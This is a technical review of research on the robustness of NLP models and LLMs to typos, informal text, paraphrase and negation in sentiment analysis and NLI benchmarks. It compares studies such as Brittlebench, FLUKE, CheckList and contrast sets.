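A model that detects typos perfectly assigns every edited text to class 1 and every unedited one to class 0. Its accuracies are 100% and 0%, so its learnability is 1. A model that can't detect typos gives the same answers whether or not the text is edited, so its learnability is 0. Zhang and colleagues repeat the measurement for several values of p and take the area under the resulting curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to edits that a model learns from few examples.

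The study tested eight edits on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and a simpler recurrent network, using film reviews, Yelp reviews and pairs of questions from the website Quora. On the film reviews, the easiest edit to learn was "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits ("qui3t"), with an average learnability score of 2.07. Keyboard typos scored 1.58 and misplaced spaces 1.36. Across the pairs of models and edits, higher learnability correlated with a larger loss of accuracy, to a statistically significant degree. Adding edited examples to the training data also helped most for the edits with high learnability.

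The amount of text each edit changes could explain part of this correlation. In Zhang and colleagues' example sentence, leetspeak alters nearly every word, while the keyboard typo alters one letter. An edit that changes more of the text is easier to detect and also removes more of what the model needs, even if detection itself does no harm. Separating these effects would require edits of equal strength. The test also involves training on random labels, and they ran it only on models trained for the task, so it does not show whether their explanation holds for a prompted LLM.

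### Slang, emoji and filler words in NLI

*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) is a rare direct comparison of encoders and LLMs on one of the original tasks. It rewrites test items from SNLI and MNLI in three informal styles. The first uses slang ("gonna", "homie"), the second replaces nouns and verbs with emoji, about three per item, and the third adds a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis. The paper tests four models on the same items: two fine-tuned encoders, ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million), and two LLMs prompted without solved examples, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives accuracy on the original items in percent and the loss for each style in percentage points.

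| Model | Dataset | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | SNLI | 89.1 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 93.1 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | 87.9 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | SNLI | 66.7 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| ELECTRA-small | MNLI | 81.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 90.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
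| GPT-4o-mini | MNLI | 82.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MNLI | 65.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The LLMs lose less accuracy than the encoders. With all three styles combined on SNLI, GPT-4o-mini keeps 88% of its above-chance accuracy, GPT-3.5-turbo 85%, RoBERTa 82% and ELECTRA 76%. How the styles rank by harm depends more on the dataset than on the type of model. On SNLI, slang does the least damage to every model, and emoji do the most to all except ELECTRA, which fillers hurt slightly more. On MNLI, fillers do the most damage of any single style to all four models. Aluguvelly suggests that emoji matter more on SNLI because its sentences describe photos and a single noun often decides the answer. Both LLMs are old, and neither was the strongest model of its time.

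Emoji and fillers seem to harm the encoders for different reasons. Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. ELECTRA's vocabulary has no emoji, so its tokeniser replaces each one with the same placeholder for unknown text. This happened in 93.6% of the emoji items, and the model had no way to recover the missing word. RoBERTa's tokeniser works with bytes and can represent any character, but it breaks emoji into several fragments, which raised the number of tokens per word by 17%, compared with 2% for fillers. The GPT models also use byte-based tokenisers, so ELECTRA's problem with unknown characters can't explain their losses.

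Fillers are ordinary words, but they don't occur in the NLI training data, and ELECTRA apparently treated them as part of the claim. Given a premise about two young boys playing football, it labelled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction. It wrongly labelled 14% of entailments as contradictions when the hypothesis had a filler, compared with 4% when the text had emoji.

Aluguvelly tested this explanation with two repairs. Translating emoji back into words before tokenisation raised ELECTRA's accuracy on the SNLI emoji items from 80.9% to 88.7%, while training on informal examples raised it only to 84.7%. For fillers, training worked better, bringing accuracy to 89.4%, compared with 82.4% for a program that stripped out known fillers. RoBERTa reached 92.7% on the emoji items with either repair. This fits the explanation, because RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps the emoji distinct, so training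 can teach the model what they mean.

Replacing words with emoji can remove a contradiction, because several words share an emoji and "man" and "boy" can become identical. The first repair, translating the emoji back into words, doesn't restore the difference, since every such emoji becomes "man". ELECTRA still came within 0.4 points of its original accuracy after this repair, so the lost detail can explain very little of the eight-point drop.

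### Typos and spaces in exam questions

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on spelling noise for recent LLMs, but it contains neither sentiment analysis nor NLI. Its main results are averages over six sets of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The edits are much heavier than a single wrong letter, since each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos by default. The table gives the loss in points for four of the six word-level edits when the prompt contains no solved examples. The last column gives retention (R) after the worst of the six edits, taking chance as 25% because most questions have four options.

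| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Function words deleted | Spaces inserted | Words split | R after worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 88% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 49% |

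Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones because their worst drops are similar (6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B). However, GPT-5 keeps about four fifths of its above-chance accuracy, while the small Llama model, which started only 18 points above chance, keeps half. Size and training therefore seem to help, but they don't remove the problem. The drops are also uncertain because they depend on which benchmarks go into the average, with 95% intervals of 4 to 10 points for Claude and 4 to 17 for GPT-5.

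The models also differ in which edit harms them most. Typos are worst for GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, while inserted spaces are worst for Claude and Llama 3.1 8B. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, spaces were the hardest edit to learn, so they should be fairly harmless under their hypothesis. The strength of the edit probably matters, since Claude lost only 0.2 points when the program added single spaces around punctuation.

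GPT-5 lost 3.7 points from spaces around punctuation and between 4.6 and 5.7 points from each of the three kinds of paraphrase, although these edits hardly affected Claude. Such uniform losses could come from some difference between test runs, but GPT-5's score barely changed when the program added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning.

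The software also counts an answer only if it is in the requested format. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below guessing, when the prompt included solved examples and had quotation marks around it, so the model must often have failed to give a readable answer. The researchers' test of step-by-step reasoning suggests that format errors contributed to Claude's losses too. That test excluded questions with unreadable replies, and Claude's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning fell from 92.0% to 89.2% under typos, deleted function words and inserted spaces. In the main results, the same three edits lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points on average. The two figures weight the benchmarks differently, so format errors may not explain the whole gap. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

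Outside multiple-choice tests, a spelling edit can make a model's answer wrong even when the model understands the question. On the HumanEval programming problems, word-level edits reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the altered words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the same model lost only 3.2 points.

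Small losses can still matter when models have similar scores. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Edits also compound, and applying two in a row to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3 8B's score by up to 45 points.

### Why two studies of rewording disagree

Romanou and colleagues found paraphrasing almost harmless for most models. Replacing words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.1 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.8, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.7. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, however, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across 23 models, and the loss was statistically significant for all but the smallest model. Changing sentence structure lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which both groups tested, lost 9.3 points from synonyms in the second study.

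The most likely reason is that the second study also reworded the answer options. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original question tests whether someone knows the name of Maslow's theory, and the edit removes that name, so a psychology student might hesitate too. Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing the questions and had people rate the results, whereas the second study relied on instructions to the rewriting model and reports no human check.

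The same study contains some evidence for this reading. In its example of a structural change, the answer options stay the same. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, the rewriting instructions protected the answer string, and the gap between the two kinds of edit nearly disappears. Synonyms lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 3.4 points, and structural changes lowered it by 2.7. So the conclusion that LLMs depend more on particular words than on grammar rests heavily on MMLU, where the two edits treated the answers differently.

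A calculation with retention supports the suspicion. Suppose rewording makes a share q of the questions unanswerable, so that every model has to guess on them. Then

s_pert − c = (1 − q) × (s_clean − c)

and R is 100 × (1 − q) for every model, however good it was to begin with. Two of the 23 models score at or below chance on the original MMLU. For the other 21, R lies between 76% and 85%, although their original accuracies range from 39% to 86%. That is roughly what we would see if the edit had spoiled about a fifth of the questions. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A sensitivity to wording that all LLMs share to the same degree would produce similar numbers, so the calculation can't prove that the items are at fault.

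It does weaken another of the study's findings, that larger models are less robust on MMLU. Model size correlates strongly with accuracy drop (0.84), but the accuracy of a model that scores barely above chance cannot drop much further. Larger models have slightly better retention, if anything. Qwen3 retains 76% with 4 billion parameters and 84% with 235 billion.

### What the edits change inside a model

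Accuracy alone doesn't show where in a model an edit causes problems. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models as they processed 300 Wikipedia passages. The study can only suggest explanations for the results above, because these models are far smaller than current LLMs and it involves no classification task.

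Chan and colleagues first measured how much each edit disrupted GPT-2's prediction of the next word. They used negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the actual text a lower probability. It was 3.9 on clean text, 5.9 with keyboard typos in 5% of the letters and 4.2 with synonyms for 5% of the words. This comparison overstates the difference between the edits, because typos in 5% of the letters affect perhaps a fifth of the words. With synonyms for 30% of the words, the value rose to 5.4, much closer to that for typos. The choice of replacement also matters, since in all six models, tokens chosen to do damage disrupted prediction more than random ones in the same positions.

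Chan and colleagues then compared the model's internal activations for clean and edited text. Typos and random letter changes left the least similarity, but tokenisation makes it hard to tell whether misspellings disturb the model's processing more deeply than synonyms do. A misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the correct one, which shifts every token after it. The activations at position 50 may then belong to different words in the two versions, so they will differ even if the model interprets both correctly. Chan and colleagues note that their similarity scores for typos and synonyms mix the effect of this shift with changes in the model's processing.

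The same problem limits their causal test. The test copies the activation of one attention head (a component that passes information between words) from the clean run into the edited run and checks how far the prediction recovers. Both texts must have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could test shuffled and randomly replaced tokens but not typos or synonyms. For shuffled and replaced tokens, recovery tended to be greater for heads that promote copies of the words they attend to. With typos, heads that normally help a model continue a repeated sequence tended to spread their attention more widely, but this correlation was modest (0.31) and does not show that the wider attention caused the worse predictions.

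## Negation, contrast sets and other edits that change the meaning

A model whose answers never change after an edit passes any typo test, but it fails when an edit changes the meaning. Suppose a sentiment model labels 90% of reviews correctly, and someone rewrites every positive review to be negative and every negative review to be positive. If the model keeps all its answers, it is now right only on the reviews it got wrong before. Its accuracy falls to 10%, far below guessing, and its retention is −100.

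*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) distinguishes fickleness, where a model changes its answer although the meaning has stayed the same, from obstinacy, where it keeps its answer although the meaning has changed. The paper treats the two as a trade-off, since training a model to ignore harmless edits may also teach it to ignore edits that change the meaning. It also notes that researchers have studied obstinacy much less.

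### CheckList and the commercial sentiment systems

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method based on the software engineering practice of checking a program's outputs without looking at its code. The user lists abilities that a task requires, such as handling opinion words or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each.

| Test type | Sentiment example | The model passes if | Can it pass by ignoring the edit? |
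|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | It answers "negative" | There is no edit |
| Invariance | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Its answer stays the same | Yes |
| Directional expectation | "You are lame." added to a tweet to an airline | Its score does not become more positive by over 0.1 | Yes |

Minimum functionality tests are sets of simple sentences with known labels. The user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and the software fills it with every combination from lists of words. The other two types of test edit existing texts and compare the model's outputs before and after, so they also work on unlabelled data.

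The directional test in the table only rules out a move in the wrong direction, so a model whose prediction doesn't change passes. A stricter directional test specifies the new label. Ribeiro and colleagues do this for pairs of duplicate questions, where replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one question makes them no longer duplicates. Their negation tests for sentiment are all minimum functionality tests.

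They ran the tests in November 2019 on the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning on SST-2, where the two models scored 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives failure rates in percent for some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
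| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place names changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
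| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

A low failure rate on typos doesn't imply that a system can handle negation. Microsoft's system changed its answer after only 5.6% of typos but got almost every sentence wrong when other words separated the negation from the praise. Google's system failed on 76.4% of much simpler sentences, such as "I didn't love the food".

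BERT and RoBERTa differ by only two points on SST-2, but BERT failed on 84.8% of sentences with the negation at the end, while RoBERTa failed on 7.2%. Both are fine-tuned encoders of about the same size, so even in 2020 not all fine-tuned encoders failed this often.

All the sentences from one template share a pattern, so a model that misreads the pattern will get nearly all of them wrong. A failure rate of 100% therefore describes a few kinds of sentence, not negation in ordinary reviews. The tests with neutral sentences are unfair to the two encoders. BERT failed on 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", but its training data, SST-2, has no neutral label. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds, and nothing in the training had encouraged BERT to give neutral sentences a probability in that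 range.

### Editing real test items so that the answer changes

Templates produce sentences that few reviewers would write. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses real test items instead. It recommends that a dataset's creators list the phenomena the dataset should cover, then make a small change to selected test items that usually reverses the label. In its IMDB example, a reviewer complains that a film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, the film "creates a deep connection", its gags are "hilarious" instead of "copious", and the label changes from negative to positive.

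Formally, a contrast set C(x) for an item x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where x′ is an edited text, y′ its correct label, d a measure of distance between texts and ε a small number. Nobody has a satisfactory d for natural language, so the experts judge for themselves whether an edit is small.

The edits have to be small so that any shortcut in the original stays in place. If a model relies on a word that appears in both versions, it will tend to give both the same answer and get one of them wrong. The experts also avoid looking at a model's output while they edit, because they might otherwise collect the weaknesses of that one model, as a searched attack does.

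Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and estimated that one person can produce about 1,000 items in a week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original test sets. A high score on a contrast set is weaker evidence about a model than a low score, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits to each item.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) gave a similar job to crowd workers. Each worker received a text and a new label and had to make the text fit that label, keep it coherent and change no more than necessary. For film reviews, the new label is simply the opposite one. An NLI pair has two texts and two possible new labels, so it yields four revised pairs. Take the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are ...". To turn entailment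 into contradiction, a worker could change the hypothesis to "Some men are asleep in bed", or keep the hypothesis and change the premise to "An empty soccer field at night". (These two revisions are illustrations.)

The choice of text to revise made a large difference. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on different data from SNLI.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
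|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

The model trained on 500,000 pairs kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy when workers had revised the hypothesis, but only 37% when they had revised the premise. This is probably because SNLI's crowd workers wrote only the hypotheses, so most of the accidental cues are there. Revising the premise changes the correct label but leaves the hypothesis and its cues intact. A network that saw only the hypotheses still reached 69% accuracy on SNLI, which supports this explanation. Its accuracy fell to 44% after retraining on a mixture of original and revised pairs, in which the same hypothesis can appear with different labels.

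A model trained on a mix of 8,300 original and revised pairs scored ten points higher on revised premises than one trained on 500,000 original pairs. Some of that gain may have come from learning the workers' editing habits, because the revised training and test pairs came from the same task. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the model trained on the mix scored 17 points lower than the other model.

### How well later models handled these edits

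Gupta and colleagues show how much fine-tuned models improved. For each set of edited items, they report the highest score among their models with at least 85% accuracy on the ordinary test set. On counterfactually edited IMDB reviews, that score was 94.5%, about two points below the same model's ordinary accuracy. On the IMDB contrast set, the edits lowered the best score by about four points, from 99.6% on the original reviews to 95.7%. The model's accuracy on the ordinary test set was also close to 95.7%, but the 99.6% suggests that the contrast set's original reviews are easy ones.

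NLI models improved too, but less completely. The best one scored 82.9% on counterfactually edited SNLI pairs, 9.2 points below its accuracy on ordinary ones, and kept 84% of its above-chance accuracy. The 2019 model with 500,000 training pairs scored 64.3% on all the revised pairs together and kept 54%. The new figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many models, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it. The improvement also didn't require prompting, since these models were still fine-tuned on one task.

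Better training data may close the rest of the gap. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality NLI dataset. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's test set, but its accuracy didn't fall much on the edited SNLI pairs.

Models do worse when they must get every item in a contrast set right. Gupta and colleagues measured this consistency for a prompted Flan-T5-11B on ten datasets. It was well above the 2020 values on four of them, including IMDB, but it stayed low on every dataset except IMDB. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset, and Llama 2 and Tülu 2 were less consistent than Flan-T5-11B on average. The ten datasets include neither SNLI nor MNLI, so these results provide little evidence about NLI.

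The edits in the IMDB contrast set may be fairly easy, so these numbers may make sentiment analysis look closer to solved than it is. In the example above, the editor replaced most of the opinion words, and a program that counts positive and negative words could probably detect the change. Such a program would have much more trouble with CheckList's sentence about the plane, in which "awful" remains and "but it wasn't" reverses the meaning.

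Gupta and colleagues ran CheckList on their 19 fine-tuned models, but only for duplicate questions and reading comprehension. All the models were over 89% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, yet their accuracy on the 53 CheckList tests for that task went as low as 51%. None reached 95% on even half of the tests. Larger models did better, but the gains levelled off. If sentiment models behave similarly, the best of them would still fail some of CheckList's simple sentences. But RoBERTa had already correctly classified most of the sentences with a negation at the end that BERT got wrong. We can't tell from the results on duplicate questions which of these is the better guide to how sentiment models would do.

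### FLUKE's edits and how people checked them

FLUKE, the set of tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, is the most useful source on this question because it applies the same edits, including negation, to fine-tuned models and LLMs. It has 17 kinds of edit for classification tasks:

- **Spelling and form:** misspelled words, changed capitals, changed punctuation, words with added prefixes or suffixes, and compound words ("new" becomes "brand-new").
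- **Sentence structure:** passive voice, two people or things swapped, and an extra word joined on with "and" or "or".
- **Meaning:** replaced words (synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words) and negation.
- **Discourse and style:** changed connectives, an added opinion word, casual English, and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.
- **Possible biases:** old-fashioned words, names and things from regions that are rare in training data, and longer or shorter text.

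Negation comes in five forms. "They were afraid of the robots" can become "not afraid", "afraid of none of the robots", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid". The last has roughly the same meaning as the original.

GPT-4o wrote the edits from instructions. A program then discarded texts that had changed more than expected, and paid annotators checked the rest in two rounds, with four people per text. In the first round, they judged whether the text was fluent and contained the intended edit. They accepted 73% of the negations but only half of the changes to prefixes and suffixes. In the second round, they labelled the edited text without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped texts that the annotators found neutral or unclear. About 100 texts remained for each edit and task.

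GPT-4o might have an advantage because it both generated the edits and was tested on them. But Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well it produced an edit and how stable its answers were under that edit.

### Negation in film reviews

For sentiment analysis, the researchers edited sentences from SST-2. The table gives U, the percentage of items on which a model's answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were fine-tuned, and the other five are LLMs that received only an instruction.

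| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Punctuation | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Words replaced | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Passive voice | 9.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Casual style | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
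| Singlish | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Opinion word added | 19.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Negation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Average of all 17 edits | 6.5 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Negation hurts performance more than any other edit does, in both the fine-tuned models and the LLMs. The only exception is Llama, for which an added opinion word is worse by less than half a point.

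The effect is smaller for LLMs. Their average U for negation is 16.9, compared with 22.9 for the fine-tuned models. The difference is about six sentences out of 96, and the uncertainty for single models is large, with 95% intervals of 16 to 32 for BERT and 10 to 24 for Llama.

According to the annotators, negation changed the correct label for 53% of the sentences. With two labels, a model with no grasp of negation that always kept its answer would go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on exactly those sentences, so its U would be 53 whatever its accuracy. If it instead reversed its answer for every negated sentence, its U would be 47. All eight models are far below both values, so even BERT usually distinguishes negations that change the correct label from negations that don't.

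Disputed labels may partly explain the difficulty that remains for the LLMs. The five systems are quite different, but all fall between 15.6 and 17.7. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before they answer, do no better than the rest. The annotators reached no majority label for 16% of the negated sentences, so some of the labels that passed the checks are probably debatable. For example, a film described as "seldom funny" would presumably be labelled negative, but "not unfunny" could be labelled positive or negative.

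Otmakhova and colleagues also edited school mathematics problems from GSM8K, whose answers are not a matter of opinion. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, and the question is how many students are not. The answer is 17. After the edit, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, and the answer is 7. On these problems, U was 15 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and 18 for Llama, but only 7 for GPT-5 and 9 for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning seems to help with negation when there is a definite answer, which makes it more likely that the equal scores on film reviews come from the labels. However, the researchers suspect that models sometimes repeat a memorised solution to the original problem, which complicates the mathematics scores.

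In sentiment analysis, four of the five LLMs are steadier than the fine-tuned models. The exception is Claude 3.5. Its average U of 8.0 is the highest of all eight models, and it changed its answers after many edits that should have been harmless, including 9% of the changes in length.

### Contradiction in dialogues

FLUKE has no NLI data. Its closest task is deciding whether the last line of a conversation contradicts the earlier lines. Negation changed the correct label for 41% of these items, so a model whose answers never changed would have a U of 41. GPT-2 comes close with 39. GPT-4o has 31, Claude 3.5 and Llama 30 each, BERT 29, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 25 each.

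On the dialogues, the LLMs are hardly better than BERT, and all the models score much closer to what a model that ignores negation would get than they do on film reviews. This is possibly because a single "not" can decide whether two statements contradict each other, whereas a review often has other words that indicate the verdict. However, the annotators agreed less on the dialogues, so disputed labels could affect these scores more. If the result does extend to NLI, negation would still be a serious weakness of LLMs there, even though they have become fairly good at handling it in sentiment analysis.

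### Whether larger models handle negation better

The 2025 preprint of FLUKE did not include reasoning models. The version that Otmakhova and colleagues published in March 2026 adds GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and compares three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the mathematics problems. They conclude that greater size makes models more robust only to surface edits. The table gives U for some of the edits.

| Edit | 8B | 70B | 405B |
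|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Words replaced | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

The results support a narrower conclusion, that the step to 70 billion parameters helped less with negation than with the other edits. It helped as much with replaced words, which FLUKE does not classify as a surface edit, as with spelling. The comparison also covers only one family of models on one task, with 100 items per edit, so the difference between 17 and 18 is one problem. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored lower on the same negated problems, which suggests that training models to reason helps more with negation than adding parameters does.

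Telling a model about the edit doesn't seem to help. When the researchers told GPT-5 that the text had been changed to contain a negation, its U for negated film reviews stayed the same.

Size helped even less in older work. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Truong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks and found that the models often answered as if the negation were not there. Larger models were no better at this, and sometimes worse, unless they had been instruction-tuned. The Llama models in FLUKE have been instruction-tuned, and the smallest of them performs worst.

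Much of the newer work on negation uses other tasks. The same 2026 paper reports that Elkins and Chun (2026) gave open-source models ethical decisions, and the models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation and 100% of the time when it used a compound one. Those rates are far higher than any in FLUKE, but they measure what a model recommends, and a model may endorse a prohibited action for reasons other than misreading "not". The citing paper's own benchmark tries to separate misreading from these other reasons. It asks each probability question without a negation and then with various kinds of negation, to test whether a model that gets the inference right without negation still does so with it.

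### Why FLUKE and Brittlebench rank the edits differently

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent edits, such as a change of style or sentence structure, disrupt models more than letter-level noise does. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions, where typos and extra spaces lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B by several points and paraphrases lowered them by less than one.

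FLUKE ranks the edits by averages over tasks, but the tasks included differ between edits. BERT's average for spelling matches its scores on film reviews and dialogues alone, while its average for casual style matches its scores on finding names in a text and working out whom a pronoun refers to. If we recalculate the averages over all four classification tasks and all eight models, U is 4.3 for spelling, 10.5 for Singlish and 11.8 for passive voice. The ranking stays the same, so the uneven averaging does not explain the disagreement with Brittlebench.

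Negation doesn't fully explain why FLUKE and Brittlebench differ, although FLUKE includes it and Brittlebench uses only label-preserving edits. With negation left out, spelling edits in FLUKE still have less effect than Singlish, casual style and passive voice, both in the recalculated averages and in most models' film review scores. Romanou and colleagues' choice to report the worst edit in each group doesn't fully explain it either, since even the average word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score about eight times as much as the worst paraphrase.

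The harm an edit does depends partly on the task. Changing capitals was among the more disruptive edits when models had to find names, because names begin with capitals. Letter noise did little harm on GSM8K in either study. Exam questions may be more vulnerable to it because one misspelled technical term can make a question hard to answer.

The strength of the edits is probably the main reason, since in both FLUKE and Brittlebench the edit that changed more of the text did more harm. FLUKE's spelling edit adds, drops or swaps letters in very little of the text, while its Singlish and casual versions can rewrite a whole sentence. In Brittlebench, typos are the heavier edit because they can affect half the words. Romanou and colleagues also found that accuracy falls further as they add more edits of the same kind.

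Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language, whereas the other study's rewrites into Singlish and casual English make the text less standard.

Brittlebench measures the net drop in accuracy, so answers that become right offset answers that become wrong, while FLUKE's U counts both kinds of change. Typos seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one, so their effect shows up in both scores. But the tiny drops for paraphrases in Brittlebench could hide a fair number of changed answers.

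## NLI test sets that target shortcuts

The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI fell into habits, and a model that has learned them can often predict a pair's label from the hypothesis alone. From 2018 onwards, researchers built NLI test sets on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. Fine-tuned models have since solved some of these sets almost completely but still do badly on others.

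### How writing habits became cues

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces the cues to the quickest ways for crowd workers to write hypotheses. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailed hypothesis, the worker replaced the woman and the two men with "at least three people". For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and for the contradiction, the word "not".

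The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Their sample neutral hypothesis also added a purpose.

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word w and label l:

PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l))] = log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

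Here p(l | w) is the share of hypotheses containing w that have label l. Suppose a word occurs in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them are contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, a contradiction is 0.8 / 0.333 = 2.4 times as likely among these hypotheses as it is overall. A word unrelated to the label has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. The researchers also added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the list by chance.

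General words such as "animal" and "instrument" point to entailment, while words such as "tall", "favorite" and "because" point to neutral. "Nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction. So do "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. No single word accounts for many examples. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MNLI's.

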